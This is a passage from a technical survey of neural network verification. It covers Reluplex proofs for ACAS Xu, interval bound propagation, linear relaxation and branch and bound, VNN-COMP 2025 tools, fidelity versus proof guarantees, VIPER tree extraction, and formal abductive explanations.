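The main test used 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had five inputs, such as the speed and course of an approaching aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs scored the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier specialised tools had handled at most 20 hidden units.

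| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead (two versions): never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | all proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
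| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | exception found | 11 hours |

The exception confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

Like Thrun's rules, these properties state that if the inputs lie in a certain region, the output meets a certain condition. But engineers already knew which rules they wanted, so nobody had to search for them. Nobody has to read the pieces into which a proof divides the region, either. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits while checking the first property. That many cases would be useless as a description of the network, but in a proof they only add computing time. Similarly, the ten thousand boxes that made Thrun's robot-arm rules unreadable would not get in the way of proving a single safety property.

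Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that the network's decision stays the same throughout a small box around one input. Thrun's search from examples also begins with a box around a single point. For one of five test points, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.1 in the inputs would alter the advisory, which took about four hours. Proving it for changes of up to 0.01 took six seconds. For another point, the advisory could change within a distance of 0.05 but not within 0.025. Repeating the test with different distances gives upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest safe box of this shape.

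*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the same algorithm for convolutional networks, a type commonly used for images.

### Training networks to have tight intervals

Gallant's forward calculation reappeared as interval bound propagation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its midpoint m(j) and its radius r(j), which is half its width. For unit i in the next layer,

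midpoint of the sum = θ(i) + Σ w(i,j)·m(j)
radius of the sum = Σ |w(i,j)|·r(j)

Subtracting the radius from the midpoint gives exactly Gallant's lowest sum, because a positive weight multiplies the low end of the interval, m(j) − r(j), and a negative weight multiplies the high end, m(j) + r(j). In this form, bounding the outputs takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

Gowal and colleagues improved the last-layer comparison by subtracting one output's formula from the other's before calculating bounds on the outputs. Suppose two output units compute h + 1 and h, where h lies between 0 and 1. Their intervals, [1, 2] and [0, 1], touch at 1, so comparing them doesn't prove that the first output is always larger. Subtracting the formulas first shows that the difference is always 1.

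The new idea was to use the bounds during training. For each training image, the program calculates the worst outputs the intervals allow, with the true class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary error and the error on these worst-case outputs. It begins with the ordinary error alone and a box of size zero, then gradually gives the worst case more weight and enlarges the box.

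For networks trained this way, intervals were nearly as informative as the bounds from a much slower solver. The table gives the verified error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong or for which the method fails to prove robustness. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images | Largest change to each pixel | Intervals alone | Slower solver |
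|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

How much a solver can prove depends heavily on the network, as a comparison with adversarial training shows. This method repeatedly searches for harmful changes to the training images and trains the network on the changed images. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1, a network trained this way misclassified only 1.34% of test images under attack. It may well have been robust on nearly all the others, but even the slower solver could not prove anything useful about it within the time limit.

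Making a network easier to verify in this way also makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for changes of up to 8/255 misclassified 50.5% of unaltered test images, compared with 16.7% for a normally trained one. The method therefore does little to help someone understand an existing network.

### Two lines around each unit

For networks that already exist, better bounds have to come from a better calculation. Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's sum z is known to lie between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, the best upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

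max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

For z between −1 and 3, this gives 0.75·(z + 1), which is 0 at z = −1 and 3 at z = 3. The lower line can be α·z for any α between 0 and 1. It is exact for an inactive unit when α = 0 and for an active unit when α = 1.

One simple rule is to choose the α that minimizes the area between the lines. In this example the area is 6 − 4α, so the rule gives α = 1. For z between −3 and 1, the area is 2 + 4α, so the rule gives α = 0. A unit that is certainly active or certainly inactive needs no approximation, because the upper and lower lines coincide.

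#### Back-substitution

The next step is to express the output in terms of the inputs before calculating any numbers. Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly start with the formula for the output and work back through the layers. To find an upper bound, they replace each hidden activation that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. They then substitute the formulas for the sums, combine like terms, and repeat the process for the layer below. Once the formula contains only inputs, they insert the ends of the input intervals.

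On the three-hidden-unit network, this gives

y = h1 + h2 + 2·h3 = x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − (x1 + x2)/2) = 2.

The inputs cancel, so the bound is exact, whereas forward intervals gave [0, 4] and Thrun's analysis gave [1, 3]. The bound would be the same if the hidden units were ReLUs, because their sums are never negative. Gowal and colleagues' improvement at the last layer is the first step of the same procedure.

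The cancellation is not always complete, and a poor choice of line can make the result worse than plain intervals. Katz and colleagues illustrate Reluplex with a small network whose output always equals its single input. Such a network can compute

y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

Let x run from −1 to 3. For the lower bound on y, the first unit takes its lower line, α·x, and the second its upper line, 0.25·(3 − x). This gives

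y ≥ α·x − 0.25·(3 − x) = (α + 0.25)·x − 0.75,

and the lowest value, at x = −1, is −1 − α. The smallest-area rule sets α to 1, so the bound is −2. With α = 0 it is −1, which is exact. Forward intervals also give −1 here. One remedy is to treat every α as adjustable and improve the final bound by gradient ascent. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early can leave the bound loose but never false.

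#### Several layers in one linear program

Thrun expected that an optimiser covering several layers at once would have to be non-linear and might then accept false rules. Bounding each unit with straight lines avoids both problems. All the layers fit into one linear program, whose answer is sound because the lines never exclude a value that the unit can take.

Optimisation-based bound tightening applies this to the inner units. Like Thrun's method, it solves two linear programs per unit, but each program includes the constraints from all earlier layers instead of one layer of weights. The programs are therefore larger, and grow with depth. Back-substitution is faster because it takes only multiplications and additions, but its bounds can be looser.

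### What separate units leave out

However well one chooses the lines, enclosing each unit separately can lose information about how the units behave together. Consider

y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The highest possible output is 2. If both units are active, the output is 2·x1, and if only one is, the output is that unit's sum, which is at most 2.

Forward intervals allow each unit to reach 2, giving a bound of 4. Each sum z runs from −2 to 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two units gives y ≤ x1 + 2, a bound of 3. No other lines can improve this bound, because the upper line already touches the curve at both ends. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the lines allow each unit to output 1.5, although each actually outputs 1.

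Validity interval analysis does better on this example. The test of whether y can reach 2.5 starts by assuming that it does. Neither unit can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5. In the lower layer, x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 keeps x1 + x2 from exceeding 1.5, and likewise x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 keeps x1 − x2 from exceeding 1.5. In the upper layer, each unit must then be at least 1. This is possible only if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, but the output there is 2, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any value above 2, though values closer to 2 take more passes.

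| Method | Network whose output is always 2 | Upper bound for the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Forward intervals | [0, 4] | 4 |
| Validity interval analysis | [1, 3] | 2 |
| Back-substitution | 2 | 3 |
| True values | 2 | 2 |

Neither Thrun's method nor simple back-substitution is better on both networks. Back-substitution keeps the relations between layers that Thrun's intervals lose, but it doesn't use the condition on the output, which Thrun's backward phase relies on.

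The two ideas also work together. Assume again that y is at least 2.5. The relaxed bound y ≤ x1 + 2 then requires x1 ≥ 0.5, so neither sum can fall below −0.5. With sums between −0.5 and 2, the upper line for each sum becomes 0.8·(z + 0.5). Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which contradicts the assumption after a single tightening.

Current tools also use the property under test to narrow the search. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, repeatedly narrows an enclosure of the inputs that could violate the property. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, removes parts of the search region that cannot contain a violation while tightening the bounds on inner units. Its developers report that this cut the size and running time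 of some control problems by more than half.

#### Splitting into cases

If a bound is too loose, a verifier can also split the problem into cases. In the example, if x1 + x2 is negative, the first unit is inactive, and the upper line for the second unit gives a bound of 2. If the first unit is active, the bound is still 3, so this case must be split again by the state of the second unit. Once both states are fixed, the output is linear and the bound is 2. The proof needs three final cases instead of the four needed to try every combination.

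This general method is called branch and bound. A verifier calculates a quick bound, stops if the bound decides the case, and otherwise splits the case. It can split by the states of the units, as here, or by dividing the input box. Thrun's general-to-specific search was already a branch-and-bound method that divided the input box. It kept every proven box as a rule, whereas a verifier can discard each box once it has dealt with it.

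### Depth and Thrun's conjecture

Whether validity interval analysis can scale to deep networks, as Thrun conjectured, depends on how quickly its bounds loosen with depth.

Bounds computed with plain intervals can loosen exponentially with depth. Suppose a layer replaces two values a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Two such layers give back a and b, but each layer multiplies the width of the intervals by √2 because the calculation treats the two results as independent. After 20 layers, inputs between −1 and 1 still produce outputs between −1 and 1, while the computed intervals run from −1,024 to 1,024. Back-substitution gives the exact range because the coefficients cancel.

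Squashing functions can narrow intervals. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so an interval shrinks from one layer to the next if the absolute values of a unit's weights add up to less than 4. Trained networks may have larger weights. An active ReLU passes on the full width of its interval.

ReLUs that could be in either state loosen the bounds further, even with back-substitution. If a unit's sum lies between −c and c, the upper line is c/2 above the true output at z = 0. Wider bounds on the sum therefore widen the gap between the lines, which widens the bounds and gaps in the next layer, so slightly loose bounds near the inputs can become very loose near the output.

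Splitting reverses this build-up, because fixing a unit's state removes its gap and tightens the bounds in all later layers. But in the worst case, the number of splits doubles with each additional unit. Training can also prevent the build-up. Gowal and colleagues plotted the interval bounds for a small network with three hidden layers during training, and the bounds went from very loose to much tighter.

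The theorem of Mirman and colleagues means that training for tight intervals cannot make the interval test complete. But Gowal and colleagues' results show that users may still be able to prove the particular properties they care about.

Thrun was therefore right to conjecture that proofs can cover deep networks without accumulating errors. But the interval step alone is usually too loose for a deep network not trained with verification in mind. Later methods made such proofs practical by adding relations between layers, systematic splitting, or both.

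### Did verification grow out of rule extraction?

The resemblances are close enough to suggest direct influence. By the mid-1990s, Thrun and Gallant were propagating intervals forward, assuming an exception and splitting boxes. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, who were still extracting rules, cite Thrun.

Three of the papers that shaped neural network verification, by Pulina and Tacchella, Katz and colleagues, and Gowal and colleagues, cite neither Thrun nor Gallant. Pulina and Tacchella follow Cousot and Cousot's 1977 theory of abstract interpretation, a way of analysing computer programs through simplified versions of them. Katz and colleagues extend the simplex method and tools for solving logical formulas. Gowal and colleagues trace their intervals to general interval arithmetic, including a 1958 paper by Sunaga.

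Pulina and Tacchella wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to investigate formal verification for this kind of learned function. Thrun had published proofs about a network model of a robot arm fifteen years earlier. They did not mention his work, perhaps because its purpose was different. Thrun presented his proofs as a way to find readable rules.

Later accounts often start the history in 2010, with Pulina and Tacchella's paper. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls it the seminal contribution. A blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), describes it as the first relevant paper the blogger found in the software verification literature.

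There is no evidence here that the later work descended from the earlier work. More likely, two groups of researchers used the same standard mathematics on similar problems. But three papers are a small sample of the field, and the later researchers may have known of the earlier work without citing it.

### What verifiers can handle now

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the best overview of current tools. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. As in Thrun's method, a tool proves a property by showing that no input can be an exception to it. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine exception and 0 for a timeout, and it loses 150 for a wrong answer.

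The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines back-substitution with adjustable lower lines and branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. NeuralSAT, which came second, combines bounds on the network with techniques from programs that solve logical formulas. SobolBox, in last place, treats the network as a black box. It samples inputs, improves the most extreme ones, and reports that a property holds if it finds no exception. Kaulen and colleagues label such answers "high-confidence but unsound". TREPAN's samples have the same limitation. (SobolBox entered only nine of the 25 problem sets, so its rank isn't a fair measure of how often sampling gives the right answer.)

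The networks vary widely in size.

| Problem set | Task | Weights and biases | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 |
| SafeNLP | sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| ViT | image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| cGAN | image generation and checking | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
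| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 |

However, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest cGAN network has 68 million weights and biases but only five inputs. The VGGNet16 properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and changing only one leaves a far smaller input space to search.

The ViT problems are more revealing because they use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. To make verification feasible, the designers used only two or three layers, fewer attention heads and a simpler type of normalisation. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the properties allow each pixel to change by only 1/255. The designers also removed the images on which a basic bound-propagation method succeeds easily, in order to test the limits of current tools.

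Many of the properties concern robustness around a single input, but some look much more like extracted rules. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor data. One group of properties, which the company calls "if-then", requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges. Another requires the estimate to move in a particular direction when certain inputs change.

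Even a proof about every single decision may not establish that a system is safe, since a controller's decisions affect its later inputs. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, show which advisories the networks give, but Katz and colleagues left verifying that following them avoids collisions to future work. Sasaki et al., in the report of a separate 2026 competition, say their problems differ from VNN-COMP's because they cover controllers interacting with a changing system over time.

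Open-weight language models now have hundreds of billions of weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16, which is itself about two thousand times as large as the transformers in VNN-COMP. Faster tools alone would not be enough to verify language models, because a verifier also needs an exact description of the allowed inputs and the required outputs. Engineers can write one for an approaching aircraft in terms of distance, speed and angle. For a requirement such as "never help with a fraud", there is no agreed way to express the relevant texts or the forbidden answers as mathematical constraints.

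## What a fidelity score guarantees and what an interval proof guarantees

Measuring fidelity takes only a supply of inputs, not a mathematical description of them, but it supports a weaker kind of claim than a proof does. Write N(x) for the class that the network gives input x, and T(x) for the class that an extracted tree gives it. The claim behind a fidelity score is

for x drawn at random from D, the probability that T(x) ≠ N(x) is at most ε,

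where D is some distribution of inputs. The claim behind an interval proof is

N(x) = C for every x in the box I.

The fidelity claim can hold even if the extracted rules and the network disagree on some inputs, wherever those inputs lie, as long as they are rare under the input distribution D. The interval claim holds for every input in the box, however unlikely, but doesn't cover inputs outside it.

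### What a sample of inputs can establish

Suppose a tree disagrees with its network on more than a share ε of inputs from D. The chance that m independent inputs all show agreement is then less than

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives ε = ln(1/δ)/m. If the tree and the network agree on all m inputs, then with confidence 1 − δ their rate of disagreement is at most ε. For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, that is 3.0/10,000, or about 0.03%. This bound does not depend on the size of the network or the number of features. The 95% confidence means that a tree with more disagreement than this would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

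A few disagreements loosen the limit only gradually. One in 10,000 raises it to about 0.047%, and ten raise it to about 0.17%.

The test inputs must come from D, and the tree must be final before the test begins. The 10,000 inputs that TREPAN collects at a node meet neither condition, because most come from the instance model and TREPAN has already used them to choose the node's split and class. Using the test inputs to pick the best of several trees also weakens the guarantee. With 31 trees, the limit rises to ln(31/δ)/m, or about 0.064%.

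Published scores are usually measured on far fewer inputs. Craven reports 96.0% fidelity for heart disease, from 303 patients. The standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04/303), or 1.1 percentage points, which makes the 95% interval roughly 94% to 98%. This calculation treats the ten rounds of testing as one sample, although each round tested a different tree against a different network. Each tree was tested on only about 30 held-back patients. Even if a tree matched its network on all 30, it could still disagree on as many as 10% of other patients.

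### Rare inputs

Suppose all the dangerous inputs lie in a region with a probability of one in a million, and the tree is wrong about every one of them. A test with 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing the region. A test would need about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the region. A system that makes a million decisions a day would meet such an input about once a day.

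Someone who knows where the region is can draw test inputs from inside it. If the extracted rules and the network agree on all 10,000 of those inputs, the 0.03% limit on disagreement applies to the region itself. This is an improvement, and it requires no more knowledge than proposing a box for an interval proof. But the region could still contain isolated exceptions, which a proof would rule out.

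Thrun's general-to-specific search covers the whole input space, so it doesn't depend on anyone guessing where the danger lies.

### The two methods compared

| | TREPAN | Validity interval analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the network's class for any input | weights, biases and squashing functions |
| Main cost | thousands of queries per node and the search for a test | many linear programs per rule |
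| Inputs covered | all of them | those inside a proven rule |
| What the user reads | one tree, with a size limit | separate rules, possibly thousands |
| What failure looks like | a wrong class, with no warning | no rule, or one that is too narrow |

The heart disease trees classified every patient and disagreed with the networks on 4% of patients. Thrun's rules never contradicted the robot-arm network, but 10,000 rules still left 15.6% of the joint configurations uncovered. These two numbers don't show which method is better, because they come from different networks and measure different things. The first is a share of real patients, and the second is a share of volume, with every configuration counted equally. Neither Thrun's paper nor Craven's thesis reports a test of both methods on the same network.

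A simple, fair test would be to complete the rule set with a default class for inputs that no rule covers, then measure its fidelity on the same held-back cases as the tree's. On the robot arm, the resulting classifier would match the network on at least 84.4% of the space, and on 92.2% if the default class matched the network on half of the uncovered space. Users would also know which of its answers were proven to match the network's.

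### The network, the arm and the program

Thrun's proof that a configuration is SAFE if a2 ≤ 90.5° and a3 ≤ 27.3° concerns only the height the network predicts. Thrun describes the network as a considerably accurate model of the arm but gives no error figure. If the network overestimates the height by 3 centimetres somewhere in that region, the rule can approve a configuration that drives the real arm into the table. The model also doesn't account for objects left on the table, such as a cup.

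A safety margin can allow for the network's error. If the network is never wrong by more than η inside the box, then proving that the predicted height is at least η establishes that the real height is at least 0. But η also needs evidence, and engineers usually estimate it by measuring errors on a sample of configurations, so the conclusion about the real arm is again statistical. Sampling can also miss the largest errors, as it did in Pulina and Tacchella's experiment.

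Fidelity scores have the same limitation. A tree can match a heart disease network perfectly and inherit all its wrong diagnoses.

The program that computes a network can also give different results from the network as a mathematical function, because the program rounds numbers. Suppose a unit is active when its sum is above 0, and for some input the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3. In exact arithmetic this is 0, so the unit is inactive. In double-precision arithmetic it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the unit is active. A rule proved in exact arithmetic can therefore fail for the deployed program when an output is extremely close to the threshold. The linear-programming software that produces the proof may also round its numbers. Thrun's paper doesn't discuss either problem. Proving the rule with a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error would solve both.

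Fidelity testing has an advantage here because it can query the deployed program itself. The answers then reflect rounding and any mistake in the code that converts a patient's record into input values.

### Checking a tree one leaf at a time

Validity interval analysis could check a TREPAN tree in the way that Thrun suggested for ordinary decision trees, with one rule for each leaf. The tests on the path to the leaf become the rule's conditions, and the leaf's class becomes its conclusion. For an M-of-N test on true-or-false features, let S be the number of the test's N conditions that hold. Inputs that pass the test satisfy the linear constraint S ≥ M, and those that fail satisfy the linear constraint S ≤ M − 1.

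The tree that TREPAN grows for the five-input unit has three leaves.

| Path to the leaf | Class | The unit's sum |
|---|---|---|
| x1 false | inactive | at most −1 |
| x1 true, 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5} fails | inactive | at most −3 |
| x1 true, 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5} holds | active | at least 1 |

All three rules are true, so the tree matches the unit on every input, and its fidelity is 100% under any distribution.

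When an M-of-N test contains numerical conditions, the path through it has to be split into regions, because the number of conditions that hold is not a linear function of the inputs. In Craven's example, an input reaches the leaf if x1 > 0.4 and it satisfies 1-of-{x1 < 0.6, x2}. The two regions are x1 between 0.4 and 0.6, and x1 above 0.4 with x2 true. The leaf's rule holds if the analysis can prove it for both regions.

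Few trees from real data would pass completely. Craven's ten heart disease trees had a fidelity of 96.0%, so they disagreed with their networks on roughly 12 patients in total, and each disagreement refutes the rule for the leaf that the patient reached. Other leaves might still pass, which would make the sampling more efficient. Suppose the leaves with proofs receive 70% of inputs. Any disagreement must then lie in the other 30%, so all the test inputs can be drawn from there. If the tree and network agree on all 10,000 test inputs, the limit on their total disagreement drops from 0.03% to about 0.009%.

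### VIPER: verifying the tree and discarding the network

If the tree is going to replace the network, it is enough to prove properties of the tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) takes this approach. It introduced VIPER, an algorithm that turns a policy, which chooses an action in each state, into a decision tree.

VIPER records states that the network visits, labels them with the network's actions, and trains a tree on them. It then puts the tree in control, records the states that the tree reaches, labels those the same way, and trains a new tree on everything collected so far. After several rounds it keeps the best tree. This deals with the problem in Craven's elevator experiment, where all the test situations arose while the network was in control.

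An earlier algorithm called DAGGER already worked this way. VIPER also takes account of how much each decision matters. It samples a state s for training in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a).

Here V(s) is the future reward the network would earn from s, and Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a first and then following the network. The minimum is over all actions, so a state gets a high weight if the worst action there would lose a lot of reward.

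An example in the paper shows why fidelity is the wrong target for a policy. One policy disagrees with the network only at the step where it must turn toward the reward, so it earns nothing. Another goes the opposite way, disagrees at every step except the last, and collects a second reward that is almost as large. Ranking by fidelity would put the first policy above the second.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward | What the solver established | Time |
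|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 out of 21 | how far each of five states can change before the action does | under 3 s per state |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 out of 250 | the tree never loses, after a repair | under 5 s |
| Pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 out of 200 | the pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |

In simplified Pong, the tree appeared to play perfectly, but the solver found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The researchers fixed the problem once by adding a test at the top of the tree and once by lengthening the paddle, and proved each time that no losing start remained. The network's own perfect score came from 50 games, which by the formula above puts an upper limit of about 6% on its rate of losing.

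The original network didn't have this flaw, so the extraction introduced it. Bastani and colleagues add that they couldn't know whether the network had other flaws. Verifying an extracted tree is therefore useful only to someone who deploys the tree.

Trees are much faster to verify than neural networks. On Pong, verifying a network with Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth, even though Reluplex measured the safe distance much less precisely. The tree was not extracted from that network, so the times show that trees are easier to verify, but not how much easier for the same policy.

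These proofs also depend on a model of how the environment behaves. The researchers had no equations for the motion in Atari Pong, so they could check only how the tree responds to small changes in its input. For the cart, they replaced the true equations of motion with a linear approximation.

Trees that are easy to verify can still be hard to read. DAGGER needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to earn a perfect score on Pong, ten times as many as VIPER needed. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through VIPER's deep trees either, even though a computer can always list the tests behind an action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. For a simulated running robot, the extracted tree had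 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, compared with 4,189 for the network.

### Proofs about single decisions

Formal explanations describe the network itself, but each covers only one decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, treat each feature value of one input as a condition and try dropping the conditions one by one. Valiant's 1984 learner uses the same procedure, but here a solver answers the subset queries. The remaining conditions form an abductive explanation, a rule that guarantees the class whatever values the other features take and that would lose this guarantee if any condition were removed.

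The solver represents each ReLU exactly. It writes the unit's sum as y − s, where neither y nor s can be negative, and uses a binary variable to force one of them to be 0, which makes y equal to max(0, sum). A failed check therefore means the rule has a real exception, whereas validity interval analysis can fail to prove a rule that has no exceptions.

The networks had one hidden layer with 10 to 20 units. The table gives averages for the faster of the two kinds of solver tested.

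| Data | Features | Features kept | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 s |
| Cleveland heart disease | 13 | 9.23 | 0.34 s |
| Back pain | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 s |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 784 | about 501 | 52.86 s |

The order of removal affects which conditions survive. On the digits, removing pixels from the top left to the bottom right tended to leave an explanation in the lower part of the image. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that such an explanation, though logically correct, may give users no reasonable hint about the decision. Searching for the smallest possible explanation took six times as long for heart disease and reduced the average only from 9.23 features to 8.92. On the digits, no such search finished within an hour.

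An explanation for a heart patient fixes about nine measurements at their exact values, so it may apply to hardly anyone else. Explaining 303 patients at 0.34 seconds each would take less than two minutes but could produce 303 separate rules. TREPAN's trees described the network's behavior for all patients with about eleven tests.

On the other hand, these proofs can show which of two inputs the network uses when the two always occur together, which fidelity on real cases cannot. In the earlier example, fever and a fast pulse always occur together, but the network uses only fever. For a patient with both, the solver finds that changing pulse cannot affect the class but changing fever can, so it keeps fever and drops pulse. It can do this because it considers every combination of values, including those that no patient has. This can also make explanations longer, because a condition must stay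 if dropping it would allow even one impossible patient to be classified differently.

#### Smaller regions and wider intervals

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) let each dropped feature vary by at most ε from its value in the input. This limit often allows the explanation to leave out more features, but it makes the guarantee local. In their example with nine features, the verifier runs once per feature. It shows that features 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 can vary together without changing the class, but that letting 4, 5 or 8 vary as well could change it, so the explanation consists of those three. For each feature kept, the verifier provides an input that shows how the class could change. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also describes using a network verifier to remove features one at a time.

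For a handwritten 2, VeriX's explanation includes dark background pixels as well as the digit's strokes, because those pixels help rule out a 0 or a 3. If no change of size ε can affect the class, the explanation is empty, and the user has to choose a larger ε to learn anything. VeriX explains incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

Exact values are awkward for numerical features. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) therefore widen each value left in the explanation into an interval, much as Thrun's search enlarged a box around one example. In their example, a student is marked out of 10 for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional project (R). The final score is the larger of 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H and R, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8 scores 8. The explanation for the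 B is Q = 5 and R = 8, because those two marks keep the score between 8 and 8.5 whatever the other marks are.

The program now widens the interval for Q in steps of 0.2. If X and H are both 10, the weighted sum is 0.3Q + 7, which stays below 9 as long as Q is at most 6.6. There is no lower limit, because R already guarantees a score of 8. It then widens the interval for R in the same way. The resulting rule is

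if Q is between 0 and 6.6 and R is between 7 and 8.8, then the grade is B.

This covers many more students than the original rule did. As in Thrun's search, the result depends on which interval the program widens first.

Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests, not neural networks. Across 38 data sets, it took an average of 7.11 seconds per explanation, and 144 seconds on the slowest. Forests are easier because their trees compare each feature with a finite list of thresholds, so the program only has to try the intervals between them. A neural network has no such list, so the program has to search in steps, and smaller steps require more calls to the solver.

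#### Larger networks

Testing one feature at a time is slow for images, but testing each feature independently and then dropping all the harmless ones is unsound, because two pixels may each be harmless alone and still change the class together. VeriX+ tests features in batches and splits a batch when the test fails. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+ as an improvement in explanation size and speed.

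Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use bound propagation to drop many features at once. For each rival class, back-substitution gives a linear upper bound on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. Suppose there is one rival, the bound is −1 at the original image, and letting each of four pixels vary could raise it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The first three add up to 0.9, so the bound stays below 0 and those pixels can vary together. Adding the fourth would bring the total to 1.5, so this bound does not justify dropping all four. With several rivals, the program has to choose as many pixels as possible without exceeding the limit for any rival, which is a knapsack problem.

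This produced smaller explanations in less time than VeriX+ on medium and large networks. It also produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10. Two other papers, *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026), keep the original definition, in which dropped features may take any value in their range. *Slice and Explain* notes that bounds can also speed up the solver.

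When the bounds are loose, Boumazouza and colleagues' program keeps pixels it could have dropped, so the explanation is true but longer than necessary. They estimate the excess by attacking the network. If changing one more pixel along with the dropped ones can alter the class, that pixel has to stay. For pixels where the attack fails, they can run VeriX+ to decide whether to keep them.
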